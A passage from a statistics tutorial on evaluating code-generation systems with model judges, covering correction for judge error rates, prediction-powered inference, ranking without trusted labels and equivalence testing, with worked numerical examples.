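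The judge scored helpfulness, which can differ from correctness, but 9.26 is too high for C# code that never works. The 450 completions covered 54 combinations of model and language, with about eight completions per combination, so a serious failure in one combination would barely affect the overall correlation. An evaluator comparing two systems should check the judge separately on each system's programs.

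### Correcting for a judge's errors

The correction for the acceptance rates of METR's maintainers also works for a model judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. It is usually written in terms of the judge's sensitivity, *Se*, which is the share of sound programs that it passes, and its specificity, *Sp*, which is the share of faulty programs that it fails. The judge therefore wrongly passes a share 1 − *Sp* of the faulty programs. If its overall pass rate is *a*, the share of programs that are really sound is

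*g* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the correction for judge errors to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and recommend it for model judges. The denominator in the correction has to be positive, which means the judge must do better than guessing.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80, and passes 90 percent of one system's programs and 86 percent of another's. Corrected for the judge's errors, the pass rates are (0.90 − 0.20)/0.75, or 93.3 percent, and (0.86 − 0.20)/0.75, or 88.0 percent. The gap grows from 4.0 to 5.3 percentage points.

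If the grader has the same error rates on both systems, the correction divides the gap between their scores and the random error in that gap by the same number, *Se* + *Sp* − 1. The correction therefore gives a better estimate of the size of a lead but no stronger evidence that the lead is real.

### A false lead from unequal error rates

The correction can make matters worse if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose two systems are both right 90 percent of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Its specificity is 0.80 for the first system but only 0.60 for the second, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The pass rates are then

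0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5 percent

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5 percent

The second system leads by 2 points because the judge misses more of its mistakes. The second system would lead even if it were right only 89 percent of the time. Grading more with the same judge would make the false lead look more certain.

Correcting both scores with the first system's error rates gives 90.0 and 92.7 percent, which widens the false lead to 2.7 points. Pooling equal numbers of faulty programs from the two systems to estimate a single specificity, 0.70, widens the lead to 3.1 points. Both scores return to 90 percent only when each is corrected with its own system's error rates.

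*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. Two models judged answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions with known answers. In biology, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 0.13 to 0.46. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident lead for the less accurate model.

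Fiedler recommends publishing *Se* + *Sp* − 1 for each system, with intervals. If the interval for the difference between systems includes zero, that does not prove their error rates are equal, since a small sample would often give that result even when the rates differ. To check whether they differ, people have to grade some of each system's programs, which removes much of the grading work saved by using one set of error rates for every system.

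### Combining model and human grades

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

var(*g*) = [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *g*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of programs that only the judge grades, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of faulty and sound programs that people grade to measure the error rates. The last term dominates when most programs are sound. Unless the judge's sensitivity is well known, the corrected score remains uncertain however many programs the judge grades.

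Prediction-powered inference uses the human grades differently. It takes the judge's average over many programs and adds the average difference between human and judge on a smaller sample. If the judge passes 900 of 1,000 programs, and on 200 others people pass 187 and the judge passes 180, the estimate is 90.0 + 3.5, or 93.5 percent. A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the judge counts:

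estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on the many programs − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the judge. The method uses the *λ* that gives the smallest variance.

The next table applies these methods to the two systems with true rates of 93.3 and 88.0 percent. For each system, the judge alone grades 1,000 programs, and people and the judge both grade a separate random sample of 200. The margins are for 95 percent intervals, with the judge's errors measured separately for each system.

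| Method | First system's rate | Lead over the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected verdicts | 90.0 ± 1.9 | 4.0 ± 2.8 |
| Human grades only | 93.3 ± 3.5 | 5.3 ± 5.7 |
| Error-rate correction | 93.3 ± 5.0 | 5.3 ± 7.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 93.3 ± 3.8 | 5.3 ± 5.7 |
| PPI++ | 93.3 ± 2.8 | 5.3 ± 4.5 |

The uncorrected verdicts have the narrowest margins of error, but those margins leave out the judge's bias. Of the other methods, only PPI++ can distinguish a lead of 5.3 points from zero. The error-rate correction does worse than using the 200 human grades alone.

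Lee and colleagues found the same result when they tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. For all seven, human grades alone would have given a more precise estimate than the correction. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to help. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85 percent on both before the correction can ever beat human grades alone. If 90 percent of the programs are sound, it needs about 93 percent.

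The correction still works if the human-graded set has a different share of sound programs from the set being compared, such as an older set with many failures, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both sets. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs a sample that represents the programs being compared, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of sound programs differs. Both methods treat the human grades as correct, so mistakes that the human graders share remain in the result.

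### Ranking systems without correct labels

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when model judges could rank systems correctly without any trusted grades, given unlimited data. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge can do this if it does better than guessing and has the same error rates for every system. Its pass rate then rises in a straight line with the true pass rate, so the system with the higher judged pass rate is the better one, even though both true rates remain unknown.

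If judges treat their own answers differently from other models' answers, the equal error rates apply only to the other models' answers. At least two such judges and four systems are still enough to recover the order of the systems.

When scores have three or more levels, the order of the systems can be impossible to determine, even with unlimited data and a judge that treats every system alike. The invented table below shows why. In it, each program deserves 0 points, 1 for partial success or 2 for full success.

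| System and assumption about the judge | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, judge always right | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Y, judge always right | 30% | 35% | 35% | 1.05 |
| X, judge overrates one in five partial successes | 10% | 87.5% | 2.5% | 0.93 |
| Y, judge overrates one in five partial successes | 30% | 43.8% | 26.3% | 0.96 |

The first two rows also show the scores the evaluator sees. If the judge is always right, X is better. If it gives 2 points to one in five programs that deserve 1, the last two rows show the true distributions and Y is better. The scores would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which case is true.

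Vossler and colleagues suggest stating assumptions about the judge's mistakes and checking whether the systems' ranking changes under other plausible assumptions. A large lead may remain under all of them.

Splitting a rubric into yes-or-no criteria only partly avoids the problem. An evaluator can rank the systems on each criterion, but the judge's errors shrink the gap on each criterion by a different unknown amount. If system A leads on documentation and system B leads on handling bad input, their weighted totals can end up in the wrong order.

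### Showing that two systems are equally good

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The eight-task comparison found no clear winner, but its interval included leads of up to 0.44 points for A. A smaller experiment would have been even less likely to find a difference.

An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference between the systems is too small to matter. The evaluator first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice, then tests whether the data rule out a lead larger than that for A and, separately, for B. Both tests succeed at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. For the eight tasks, that interval runs from 0.00 to 0.40, so the systems are equivalent with a margin of 0.5, but the result is undecided with a margin of 0.3.

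*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test. Its 47 raters judged ten systems' answers to 62 questions, ten of them about coding, without knowing which system had written each answer. The score, from 0 to 100 percent, measured how far an answer departed from an expert's reference answer. Eight of the systems averaged between 77.6 and 80.5 percent.

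An ordinary test found no significant difference among the eight (*p* = 0.27), and the paper calls them "statistically indistinguishable". The researchers then ran equivalence tests on all 28 pairs. Every pair was equivalent within 5 points, and 24 were equivalent within 3.

Comparing the published scores question by question shows that Qwen's answers departed from the reference by 2.9 points more than Llama's on average, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.8. The two systems therefore differ, but by less than the 5-point margin. The ordinary test missed this difference because it ignored the pairing and so counted the varying difficulty of the questions as noise. The paper describes its equivalence tests as unpaired too. For these two systems, an unpaired test would narrowly fail to confirm equivalence (*p* of about 0.06), but the paired interval confirms it.

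Aledhari and colleagues chose 5 points because the two best systems were about 30 points ahead of the rest. Someone choosing among the other eight systems might care about smaller differences. The score also penalises good answers that differ from the reference, which is a serious drawback for open-ended code.

For the word counters, a possible margin is 0.15, the amount that one point for documentation adds to the total under the rubric. Many users would not choose a program because of that point. With the system-by-judge variance of 0.04 assumed earlier, confirming equivalence within this margin would take at least ten judges, even with an unlimited number of programs and a measured difference of exactly zero.
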